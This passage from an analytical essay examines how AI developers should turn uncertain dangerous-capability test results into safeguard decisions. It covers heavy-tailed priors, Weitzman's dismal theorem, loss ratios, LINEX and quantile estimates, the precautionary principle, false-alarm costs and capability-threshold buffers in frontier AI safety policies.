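The horseshoe pulls a very large score back by roughly 2/d standard errors, where d is the score's distance from the centre in standard errors. A score 10 standard errors out therefore drops by about 0.2, whereas the normal prior in the virology example would pull it back by 8. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) shows that this protection comes from the heavy tail, not the horseshoe's particular formula.

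The virology score is only 2.5 standard errors above the average, too close for us to conclude much from such results about extremes. Still, a Cauchy prior with the same interquartile range as the normal prior gives an estimate of about 32 and a 23% chance that the true ability is above 40. Both figures are close to those from the mixture prior, although the two priors have very different shapes.

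Pericchi and Perez also show that the Cauchy estimate is the best estimate for someone who holds the normal prior but wants to penalise errors about exceptional cases more heavily. An estimate of 32 could therefore reflect either a belief that jumps happen or a judgment about which errors matter most. A tester should say which, so that nobody counts the caution twice.

### Averages and thresholds

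Even with a good prior, the posterior mean, which is the average of the values that remain plausible, is the wrong summary for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Thomas Louis proved in 1984, for normal curves, that posterior means are too bunched together. Malay Ghosh extended the result to other distributions in 1992, according to *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011). The reason is that the variance of the true values has two parts:

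variance of true values = average remaining uncertainty + variance of the posterior means

For the virology test with a normal prior, the variance of the true abilities is 25, which is the sum of the posterior variance (20) and the variance of the posterior means (5). The posterior means therefore have a standard deviation of 2.2, while the true abilities have one of 5. Out of 1,000 such models, about 23 would have a true ability above 30. But a posterior mean above 30 requires a score above 70, which only about one model in 260,000 would reach. A company that counted the estimates above 30 would almost certainly find none. The problem is milder under the mixture prior, where about 25 models in 1,000 would have a true ability above 40 and about 10 would have a posterior mean above 40.

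Adding up the exceedance probabilities gives the right number on average. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, note that posterior means minimise squared error but can do poorly at ranking cases or showing how widely they are spread. They propose a single set of estimates that does reasonably well on all three goals. According to *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, these estimates are more sensitive to a wrong assumption about the population. Exceedance probabilities are sensitive to it too. Replacing the normal prior with the mixture moved the virology estimate by only six points but multiplied the exceedance probability by about 500.

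Which model looks most worrying also depends on whether models are ranked by their estimated ability or by their probability of exceeding a threshold. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) finds that, when only a fixed share of cases can be selected, ranking by posterior mean favours cases with precise measurements. In its comparison, ranking by the probability of exceeding a threshold favoured noisier ones. For example, with the normal prior, a second model that scored 31 on a test with a standard error of 5 has a slightly higher estimate than the new model, 25.5 against 25, but a smaller chance of a true ability above 30, 10% against 13%. A developer with money for one more test would do better to test the new model, because less is known about it.

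### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The normal prior treats the standard deviation of 5 as a known fact, although the developer had to estimate it from a few earlier models. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman examined the consequences of that kind of uncertainty, with climate change as the main example. In the model of Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, outcomes follow a distribution, such as a normal curve, with an unknown standard deviation s. The prior for s is proportional to s^(−k), and the analyst updates it with n observations. Averaging the possible normal curves gives a Student's t-distribution, and far from its centre the density falls in proportion to

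1 / distance^(n + k)

This is a heavy tail. More observations make it fall faster, but no finite number turns it into the tail of a normal curve.

The effect can be large when data are scarce. Suppose the developer knows the earlier models' true abilities, has estimated the standard deviation of 5 from them, and uses the common choice k = 1. The table below gives the chance that the next model's ability is above 40, before it is tested.

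| Basis for the standard deviation of 5 | Chance above 40 |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.003% |
| Estimated from 20 models | 0.035% |
| Estimated from 6 models | 0.36% |

Weitzman's dismal theorem combines this tail with the harm from a disaster. As consumption falls toward zero in the model, the value of one more unit rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability of the disaster falls only as a power of that scale. For large enough disasters, the value rises faster than the probability falls, so society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of present consumption for one guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman keeps this sacrifice finite by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall. The theorem states that for any fixed amount of data, the sacrifice grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

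William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a heavy tail alone is not enough. In a simplified version where the probability of very low consumption follows a power law, the expected value is infinite only if

risk aversion ≥ 1 + tail exponent

A larger exponent means a thinner tail. Nordhaus measured the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for falls of more than roughly 15%. The exponent for the very largest falls was about 2.4, but this estimate is much less certain. An exponent of 3 would require risk aversion of at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show. Weitzman's own numerical examples use 2.

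Nordhaus also objected to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad, because society would then have to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. The infinity also disappears if the uncertain quantity has an upper limit. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably not warm the planet by more than about 12°C.

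These are good objections to the infinite result, but they don't remove the heavier tail. Weitzman accepted that a limit would make the answer finite, but argued that the answer would then depend heavily on where the analyst put the limit. An AI developer estimating the probability that a model's ability exceeds 40 can't get an infinite answer, because a probability cannot be more than 1. The useful part of the theorem is its first step, which shows that extreme abilities are more likely when the standard deviation is poorly known.

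Nordhaus suggests checking whether a decision keeps changing as more extreme cases are included. For example, an engineer writing a building code can plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. If the best rule soon stops changing, the engineer can safely leave out more extreme earthquakes. If it keeps changing, the decision depends mainly on the tail, and the engineer needs a defensible limit on how extreme an earthquake to consider.

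### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low probability can be wrong for reasons that its calculation leaves out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

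In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the overall probability. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, so the report's figure has almost no effect on the total.

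The same formula applies to the 0.04% from the normal prior. Give that calculation a 10% chance of being unsound, and suppose that in that case there is a 10% chance that the model's ability is above 40:

0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%

The chance is now about 26 times higher. The mixture prior allows for error in a similar way, but it also uses the score to update the chance that the normal curve was wrong.

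Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations to estimate the chance of a flaw. In the virology case, the theory is that scores on the question set reflect the dangerous capability, the model is the normal curve, and the calculations include any software that processed the scores. If these have a 95%, 95% and 99% chance of being adequate, the whole argument has an 89% chance of being sound.

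Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. The 11% figure overstates the problem, because most of those errors were slips in rounding or copying, which need not change a conclusion. But even the retraction estimate is far larger than some published risk estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference on global catastrophes, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

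One objection is that a flaw in a risk estimate could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher. An estimate close to 100% would move down for the same reason. Allowing for flaws therefore matters mainly for confident claims of safety or danger, and hardly changes a probability such as 11%.

Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, so the doubt never disappears. However, a second argument can shrink it if its flaws are independent of the first's. In the one-in-a-billion example, if the second argument were as good as the first, the chance that both are flawed would be one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe given that both are flawed were still one in 1,000, the overall probability would be about two in a billion.

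The weak point in this reasoning is that there is seldom any evidence for estimating the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. If the developer had put that chance at 0.1% instead of 10%, the corrected probability would have been 0.05%, barely above the original.

### Whether the tail can come from data

Defenders of base rates can make the same complaint about the 21%, because the developer assumed the 5% chance of a jump. Changing only that assumption greatly changes the result for a score of 45.

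| Assumed chance of a jump | Chance above 40 before the test | Chance above 40 after the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 21% |
| 10% | 5% | 32% |

In every row, the test multiplies the odds by between 9 and 13. The rest of the difference between rows comes from the prior odds. The criticism that the result depends on an assumed tail is correct, but it applies equally to the first row, since a normal prior also assumes a tail. A developer who uses a normal prior has assumed that jumps essentially never happen.

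A short record of earlier models is not enough to choose between these rows. If each model had a 5% chance of being a jump, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 models. Twenty models without a jump are compatible with rates up to about 14%. Pericchi and Perez had the same difficulty with 18 baseball players. Standard scores for comparing statistical models, where lower is better, were 52.1 for the normal prior and 52.5 for the Cauchy. This difference is far too small to identify the tail, since each score has a standard error of more than 3.

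The record of advance forecasts that would help developers choose between counts and trends could also narrow this range. With several hundred forecast errors, measured in standard deviations, developers could tell whether results four standard deviations out happen about once in 32,000 times, as a normal curve implies, or closer to once in 100. The record would have to include tests with unsurprising results. It would contain less information than its size suggests, because a model that improves sharply on one test often does so on several.

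Whether an improvement counts as a jump also depends on the scale. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks like a jump on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network but a less abrupt improvement on Irregular's hacking challenges, so a developer could make jumps look common or rare by choosing the scale after seeing the results.

Developers can measure the tail of the test's errors more directly by retesting every model that scores unusually well with newly written questions and recording how often the high score disappears. If one in three surprising scores disappears, the next one deserves much less weight than if one in 50 does.

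Better evidence about the new model also makes the assumed chance of a jump less important. With about 11 times as many questions, the virology test would have a standard error of 3 instead of 10. If the model still scored 45, the probability that its true ability is above 40 would be 93% with an assumed 1% chance of a jump and 94% with a 10% chance. The normal prior would still give only 26%. So with enough evidence, the exact chance assigned to a jump matters little, as long as the prior allows for one and the extra questions don't share a flaw with the original ones.

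## Unequal costs of a miss and a false alarm

Few developers have that much evidence before a launch. In the virology example, one positive result from a weak test left an 11% probability that the model has the capability, so it probably doesn't. Whether to add safeguards anyway depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The developer could treat the capability as absent when the model has it (a miss) or as present when the model lacks it (a false alarm).

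### The loss-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that the model has the capability. If the developer launches without safeguards, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If the developer adds them, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Safeguards are therefore the better choice when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The loss ratio, L, is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives

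p / (1 − p) > 1/L

The left side is the posterior odds. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards when the odds exceed 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. The 11% is far above that threshold, and would justify safeguards whenever a miss is more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm.

At a loss ratio of 100, the 2% prior was already above the threshold for safeguards before the test. Only a clean result could have changed the decision, by lowering the probability to 0.9%. A positive result multiplies the odds by 6 and a clean one by 0.44, so at this loss ratio the test can change the decision only if the prior is between about 0.17% and 2.2%. Below that range, safeguards are not justified even after a positive result, and above it they are justified even after a clean one.

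The choice of reference class therefore determines whether the test can change the developer's decision. Of the four priors the developer could draw from past models (0.8%, 4.5%, 10% and 16%), only the lowest falls inside the range. A developer who accepts any of the others should add safeguards whatever the test result, and could save the cost of running the test.

Inside the range, the test reduces expected cost most when the prior is close to the line. If a false alarm has a cost of 1, then with a 1% prior the best choice without a test has an expected cost of 0.99, and following the test result lowers this to 0.50. With a 2% prior, following the result lowers the expected cost only from 0.98 to 0.90.

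### What goes into the loss ratio

The figure of 100 is an assumption, and it should not simply compare a catastrophe with the price of some safeguards. A capability seldom leads all the way to an attack, and safeguards do not stop every attacker. A better starting point is

L = (expected harm that safeguards would prevent if the capability is present / cost of safeguards) − 1

The 1 is subtracted because the developer also pays for the safeguards when the model does have the capability. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, that a capable model without safeguards has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leading to one, and that safeguards would halve this chance. The safeguards would then prevent $500 million of expected damage a year. If they cost $5 million a year, L is 99. If the chance of an attack is instead one in 10,000, L falls to 9 and the line rises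 to 10%, so the 11% only just justifies safeguards. At one in 100,000, safeguards would prevent only as much expected damage as they cost, even if the model certainly had the capability.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends this kind of calculation for misuse, with thresholds based on expected harm and an explicit model of how a release leads to damage. It acknowledges that the calculation for biological risks still lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. Without those estimates, two careful analysts could easily arrive at loss ratios that differ tenfold.

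The answer also depends on whose costs count. A developer pays for safeguards but would bear only part of the damage from an attack. If the company in the example expected to bear 5% of the damage, its private loss ratio would be 4 and its line would be 20%. It would launch without safeguards at a probability of 11%, even though society would be better off with them.

### Kaur's standard of evidence

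Kaur turns the rule into a standard that a clean result has to meet. By Bayes' rule, a clean result is strong enough to justify a launch only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

With a 2% prior and a loss ratio of 100, the standard is a maximum of 0.49, which the virology test narrowly meets at 0.44. Raising the prior to 10% lowers the maximum to 0.09, and the test's value is about five times that.

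In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe launch 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the launch is unsafe. A clean result then justifies launching only if its likelihood ratio is 0.01 or less. To distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 1% from half that rate, the regulator needs 915 clean prompts. The same comparison takes 9,204 prompts for a rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Only the first number is within reach of current test suites.

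A low prior can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. If the regulator began at 2% instead of even odds, about 1,430 clean prompts would be enough at the 0.1% rate. The regulator would be relying on an opinion about earlier models in place of the other 7,800 or so, and a sceptical reader may not share that opinion. Kaur therefore asks laboratories to publish the loss ratio and the prior odds with each clean result, so that readers can redo the calculation with their own values.

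### Moving the estimate instead

Another approach builds the unequal costs into the estimate itself. An engineer who underestimates the highest water level behind a dam makes a worse mistake than one who overestimates it, and may reasonably report a figure above the average forecast. In 1975 the economist Hal Varian, writing about property assessment, introduced a penalty for this purpose called LINEX, because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other:

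loss = b × [exp(a × error) − a × error − 1]

The error is the estimate minus the truth, and b is a positive number that sets the scale. When a is negative, underestimates produce a larger loss than overestimates of the same size. With a = −0.5, the loss from an estimate 4 points too low is about 4 times the loss from one 4 points too high. For errors of 10 points, the ratio is about 36.

Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, gives the estimate that minimises the expected penalty when the remaining uncertainty follows a normal curve:

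estimate = mean − a × variance / 2

For a negative a, this raises the estimate by |a| × variance / 2. With the normal prior, the virology score of 45 led to a mean of 25 and a variance of 20, so the LINEX estimate is

25 + 0.5 × 20 / 2 = 30

The adjustment shrinks as the evidence improves. With a variance of 4, it would be only one point.

LINEX is very sensitive to the tail. Under the mixture prior, which allows for occasional jumps in ability, the same penalty raises the estimate from 31 to about 53, above the raw score. If the remaining uncertainty follows a heavy-tailed curve such as Student's t, the expected penalty is infinite for every estimate, so the method gives no answer.

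A quantile estimate is less fragile. Suppose each point of underestimation is k times as bad as each point of overestimation. The best estimate is then the value that the truth falls below with probability k/(k + 1). For k = 9 this is the 90th percentile, or 30.7 under the normal prior, and for k = 100 it is roughly the 99th, or 35.4. *Real Estate Price Prediction* applied this penalty, the LINEX penalty and an asymmetric quadratic penalty to the same properties and calculated how far each would move the predicted price. The three penalties generally give different estimates, so a tester who reports a "cautious estimate" has to say which one produced it.

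When k equals L, the quantile estimate and the loss-ratio rule lead to the same decision, because the estimate is above a capability threshold exactly when the probability of exceeding that threshold is above the rule's cutoff. For a threshold of 40, the estimate of 35.4 is too low and the 0.04% chance of exceeding 40 is below the 1% cutoff, so safeguards are not warranted under either method. With the mixture prior, the chance rises to 21% and safeguards are warranted under both. A developer can use either method, but should not use one after the other.

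### Who should weigh the costs

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should consider the costs of error when they judge a hypothesis. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting one *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing these costs. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

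Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. For example, a doctor may want to give a batch of polio vaccine to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is free of live virus could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so no single verdict suits both. Jeffrey considered applying the strictest user's standard to everyone but rejected it, because the verdict would then be wrong for users with less at stake.

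AI evaluations also have several users. Given an estimate of 11%, a developer with a loss ratio of 100 should add safeguards to a public launch. A programme that gives the same model only to vetted biologists might have a loss ratio of 5, because its users are less likely to attack anyone and lose more when the model refuses. Its threshold would be about 17%, so it could reasonably leave the safeguards off. If the tester had raised the estimate to 30% with the public launch in mind, the biologists would lose access unnecessarily.

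Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says a probability is 11% accepts the hypothesis that it is 11%, and so must also judge whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that the objection was weighty and that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports probabilities.

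Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates the problem with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year experiment on rats that became central to setting legal limits. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted, and called four votes out of seven a consensus. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have worked, because other liver damage on the slides revealed which rats had received more.

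Pathologists make dioxins look safer if they count borderline growths as harmless, and more dangerous if they count them as cancer. They make this choice before anyone calculates a probability, and a regulator who receives only the probability cannot undo it. The same is true of the assumptions behind the calculation. Countries that assumed dioxins are harmless below some dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed no such safe dose. Douglas concludes that scientists must consider the consequences of error when they make such choices, but she thinks wanting a result to be true is never a reason to believe it.

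An AI tester makes similar choices when deciding whether incomplete laboratory instructions count as a success. If a model gives 12 clearly usable answers and 8 borderline ones in 200 attempts, the success rate is 6% or 10%, depending on the grading. The tester can follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting both. That works for a few large choices, but not for the hundreds of small ones in a long evaluation. With those, Douglas is right that somebody's view of how bad a miss or a false alarm would be will affect the result. This still affects the result much less than deliberately raising the final estimate, and the tester can limit the effect by writing down the grading rules before seeing the answers.

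### Counting caution twice

Suppose the tester reports the LINEX estimate of 30 and the manager mistakes it for the ordinary average, with the same standard deviation of about 4.5. The manager calculates a 1.3% chance that the model's ability is above 40 and orders safeguards because this exceeds the 1% line. The correct chance under the normal prior is 0.04%, which would justify safeguards only if a miss were at least about 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that always worked this way would act as if its loss ratio were about 3,500, although everyone in it believed the ratio was 100.

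The problem grows with the number of people who handle the estimate. If three people in turn each double the odds as a precaution, an estimate of 11% becomes about 50%, even though no single adjustment looks extreme.

It is also hard to detect afterwards. Zellner discusses economic forecasters who mostly underestimated inflation and overestimated growth. They might have been irrational, or affected by an unusual period, or deliberately leaning toward the less costly error, and Zellner points out that the record of errors alone cannot show which. Someone who assumes the lean was deliberate can calculate its strength from the average error:

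a = −2 × average error / average variance

If a tester's estimates average 5 points too high with a variance of 20, then a = −0.5, as in the virology example. But a tester who believed that jumps in ability were common could produce the same pattern without being deliberately cautious. To check its testers' accuracy, a company therefore needs to record their estimates before anyone applies a safety margin.

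### Precaution as a principle

Many laws and treaties express the concern about misses as a precautionary principle, which broadly requires protection against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI in international law and notes that the principle began with environmental protection and later spread to public health and dangerous technologies. The principle has no agreed wording, and Steel writes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that it "remains notoriously difficult to define" despite a massive academic literature.

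According to a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel's solution is a template in which each version of the precautionary principle combines a type of harm, a level of knowledge about its cause and a recommended precaution. One possible version is that a developer should postpone launching a model if it could plausibly help someone cause mass casualties. Steel requires the parts to be in proportion. A version must not forbid its own precaution, and among precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those with fewer harmful side effects.

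The first of these requirements answers an objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strongest versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Safeguards that block questions about viruses also hinder people developing vaccines, so a rule against any possible harm would forbid both adding the safeguards and leaving them off. The objection defeats a principle based only on whether a risk exists, but it doesn't apply to the loss-ratio rule, which weighs the harm from a miss against the harm from a false alarm.

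In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposes a narrow precautionary principle for only the most serious risks. A loss ratio of 100 leads to much the same behaviour.

The principle can also blur the difference between belief and action. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) points out that people use it as a rule for choosing actions, a requirement on how to make decisions, and a rule about what to believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* likewise separates versions about standards of evidence from those that guide action. A company that applies a belief version when it estimates a risk and an action version when it decides how to respond has counted its caution twice.

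Others want to put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes researchers who want risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. The paper criticises this stance, while agreeing that evidence is indispensable. The loss-ratio rule supports part of the demand, because a false alarm is worse when the policy is expensive or permanent, and acting then requires a higher probability of danger. But someone who insists on a 95% probability before acting implies that a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. That ratio is hard to believe for a filter on virology questions, though it might be right for a ban on a useful technology.

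Applying a threshold for action also requires a probability, and there may be no good way to get one. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this objection to precaution about AI suffering, on the grounds that nobody can apply the principle with confidence if nobody can say which side of the threshold a system is on. In the virology example, the objection doesn't apply after a positive test, because the four priors gave probabilities from 5% to 53%, all above the 1% line. It does apply after a clean test, because the probabilities ranged from 0.4% to 8%, on both sides of that line, and the developer would have to choose between the priors.

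### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The rule works poorly when the stakes are extreme. If a miss could end civilisation, someone might put the loss ratio at a billion, and the probability threshold for requiring safeguards would fall to one in a billion. Almost any story about how a model could cause such a disaster would then be enough to require safeguards, and no clean test of realistic size would be enough to remove them. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. He also assigned numbers to Socrates' defence of philosophical inquiry and found that if knowledge is valuable enough, seeking it is rational even when the probability of success is 0.001.

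Karnofsky's reason for distrusting large claims that are hard to check usually applies to a loss ratio of a billion. A speculative enough analyst could also make a false alarm look as harmful as a miss, by arguing that safeguards might delay research that would have stopped the next pandemic. The ratio then depends on two wild guesses, and a small change in either can reverse the decision.

Some people would ignore probabilities below a fixed floor, such as one in a million. This keeps the most fanciful scenarios from determining the decision, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the risk. A thousand separate routes to disaster, each with a probability just under one in a million, add up to almost one in 1,000, so a floor should apply to the total. The virology case doesn't need a floor, because 11% is not a tiny probability and the loss ratio already includes the low chance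 that a capability leads to an attack.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms waste engineering time and computing, drive away customers, and deny honest users the benefits of a model when it refuses their requests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists medicine, agriculture and clean technology among the fields that could gain from AI, and recommends balancing such benefits against material risks. People may also stop listening to warnings that keep proving false, and that loss of trust is harder to measure.

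The best data on this come from tornadoes, because about 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false warnings, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The share fell nationally over the period, which they estimate reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. The effect was about as large as that of giving people more time to prepare. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

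That study did not observe whether people took shelter. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people and also found that beliefs about false alarms did not match the local record, but in their survey the actual record did predict behaviour.

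These results are difficult to reconcile. Lim and colleagues relied on people's reports of what they had done, and about 30% of their respondents' counties had a false-alarm share of 100%. Some of those counties may have had only a few warnings. Their shares would then be poor measures of how reliable warnings usually are, which could hide a real effect. Simmons and Sutter used deaths instead of surveys, so their evidence deserves considerable weight, but they cannot rule out that areas with more false alarms differ in some way their analysis missed. Their evidence therefore does not settle whether false alarms make people respond less.

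Misses can also damage trust. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others, which found that both false alarms and undetected tornadoes lowered confidence in the weather service. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how US forecasters accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false warnings.

An AI developer with a 1% threshold would raise false alarms even more often than tornado forecasters do, since 89% of the positive results in the original virology example were false. But tornado warnings work only if residents respond, while safeguards work even if nobody believes the alarm. False alarms therefore threaten trust more when a developer warns the public or asks a government to act than when it quietly adds a filter.

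The loss ratio can include this danger. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that officials act on the next real one by one percentage point. If the loss from a miss is 100 and the loss from a false alarm is 1, the reduced trust adds another 1 to the loss from a false alarm. The loss ratio falls to 50, and the line for raising an alarm rises to about 2%. If each false alarm lowered the chance by ten percentage points instead, the line would rise to almost 10%, and the 11% would only just justify an alarm.

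### Reversibility and the value of waiting

A developer can revise its decision later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For the developer, this could mean launching with safeguards, running a thorough test over the next three months, and removing the safeguards if the test finds no dangerous capability.

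Suppose a year of needless safeguards counts as a loss of 1 and a year of a capable model without safeguards as a loss of 100, with both building up evenly over the year. If the model has an 11% chance of being capable, keeping the safeguards on all year has an expected loss of 0.89. Suppose also that the thorough test takes three months, detects 99% of capable models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the developer keeps the safeguards on during the test and then follows its result, the expected loss falls to 0.34, excluding the price of the test. If the developer leaves them off until the result arrives, the expected loss is 2.84, nearly all of it from the three months without safeguards.

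The option is worthless if the test is too weak. With a detection rate of 90%, a clean result would lower the probability only from 11% to 1.3%, which is still above the line, so the developer would have to keep the safeguards on regardless of the result. By Kaur's standard, the likelihood ratio of a clean result must be no more than about 0.08, which here requires a detection rate of at least 92%. A test that takes a year also has little value if a new model replaces the old one after six months.

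Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, the internal parameters that let anyone run it. A developer can add safeguards later to a model on its own servers, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If people will use the model for five years, publishing a dangerous one creates five years of risk, while delaying a harmless one for a three-month test loses only three months of benefit. If the yearly losses are the same as before, the loss ratio rises twentyfold, from 100 to 2,000, and the line falls to 0.05%. Even the 0.9% chance of danger that remains after a clean result on the weak test would then be a reason to hold back the weights until the thorough test is complete.

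Sunstein adds that irreversible harms can exist on both sides. The death of a patient whose treatment arrived three months late is also a permanent loss, and an accurate loss ratio has to include it in the harm from the delay.

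## How company policies and laws act on uncertain evidence

Few AI companies state how much worse they think a miss would be than a false alarm. Their policies name capability thresholds, the levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and staff decide whether a model has reached one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies and finds that most of their policies compare test results with these thresholds.

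The policies differ most when tests don't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Some rules require safeguards only if the evidence shows that it has, while a cannot-rule-out rule requires them unless the evidence shows that it hasn't. A company can also set a warning level below the threshold, which leaves a safety buffer between the two.

Any rule that triggers action at a given probability implies a loss ratio, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. The table applies four such rules to the virology example, where the model had an 11% chance of having the capability after a positive test.

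| Rule | Adds safeguards above | Implied loss ratio | Decision at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the threshold is crossed | 95% | 1/19 | No safeguards |
| More likely than not | 50% | 1 | No safeguards |
| Cannot rule out, if "ruled out" means below 5% | 5% | 19 | Safeguards |
| Cannot rule out, if "ruled out" means below 1% | 1% | 99 | Safeguards |

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules released on September 19, 2023, included a buffer because models keep improving between tests. The policy measured the buffer in effective compute, the computing used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic planned to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the threshold. A model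 that narrowly avoided the warning could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the full sixfold buffer would last about nine months and the remaining factor of 1.5 about two.

To use such a buffer, testers have to convert compute into test scores. Suppose the threshold on the virology test is 40 and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A sixfold increase then adds 7.8 points, so the warning level should be 32.2. But if a tenfold increase could add anything from 5 to 20 points, the warning level could be anywhere from 24 to 36.

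In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not make this conversion reliably, and the admission remains on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer and could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It had also left basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers, out of some tests. This makes a model look further from the threshold than it is, which uses up part of the buffer unnoticed.

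Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, acknowledged the problem with predictions. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush elicitation. This was a reasonable trade, but if models improve at the same speed, a longer interval requires a larger buffer.

Performance may not improve smoothly on every test. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A buffer based on complete successes would have given no warning of that change.

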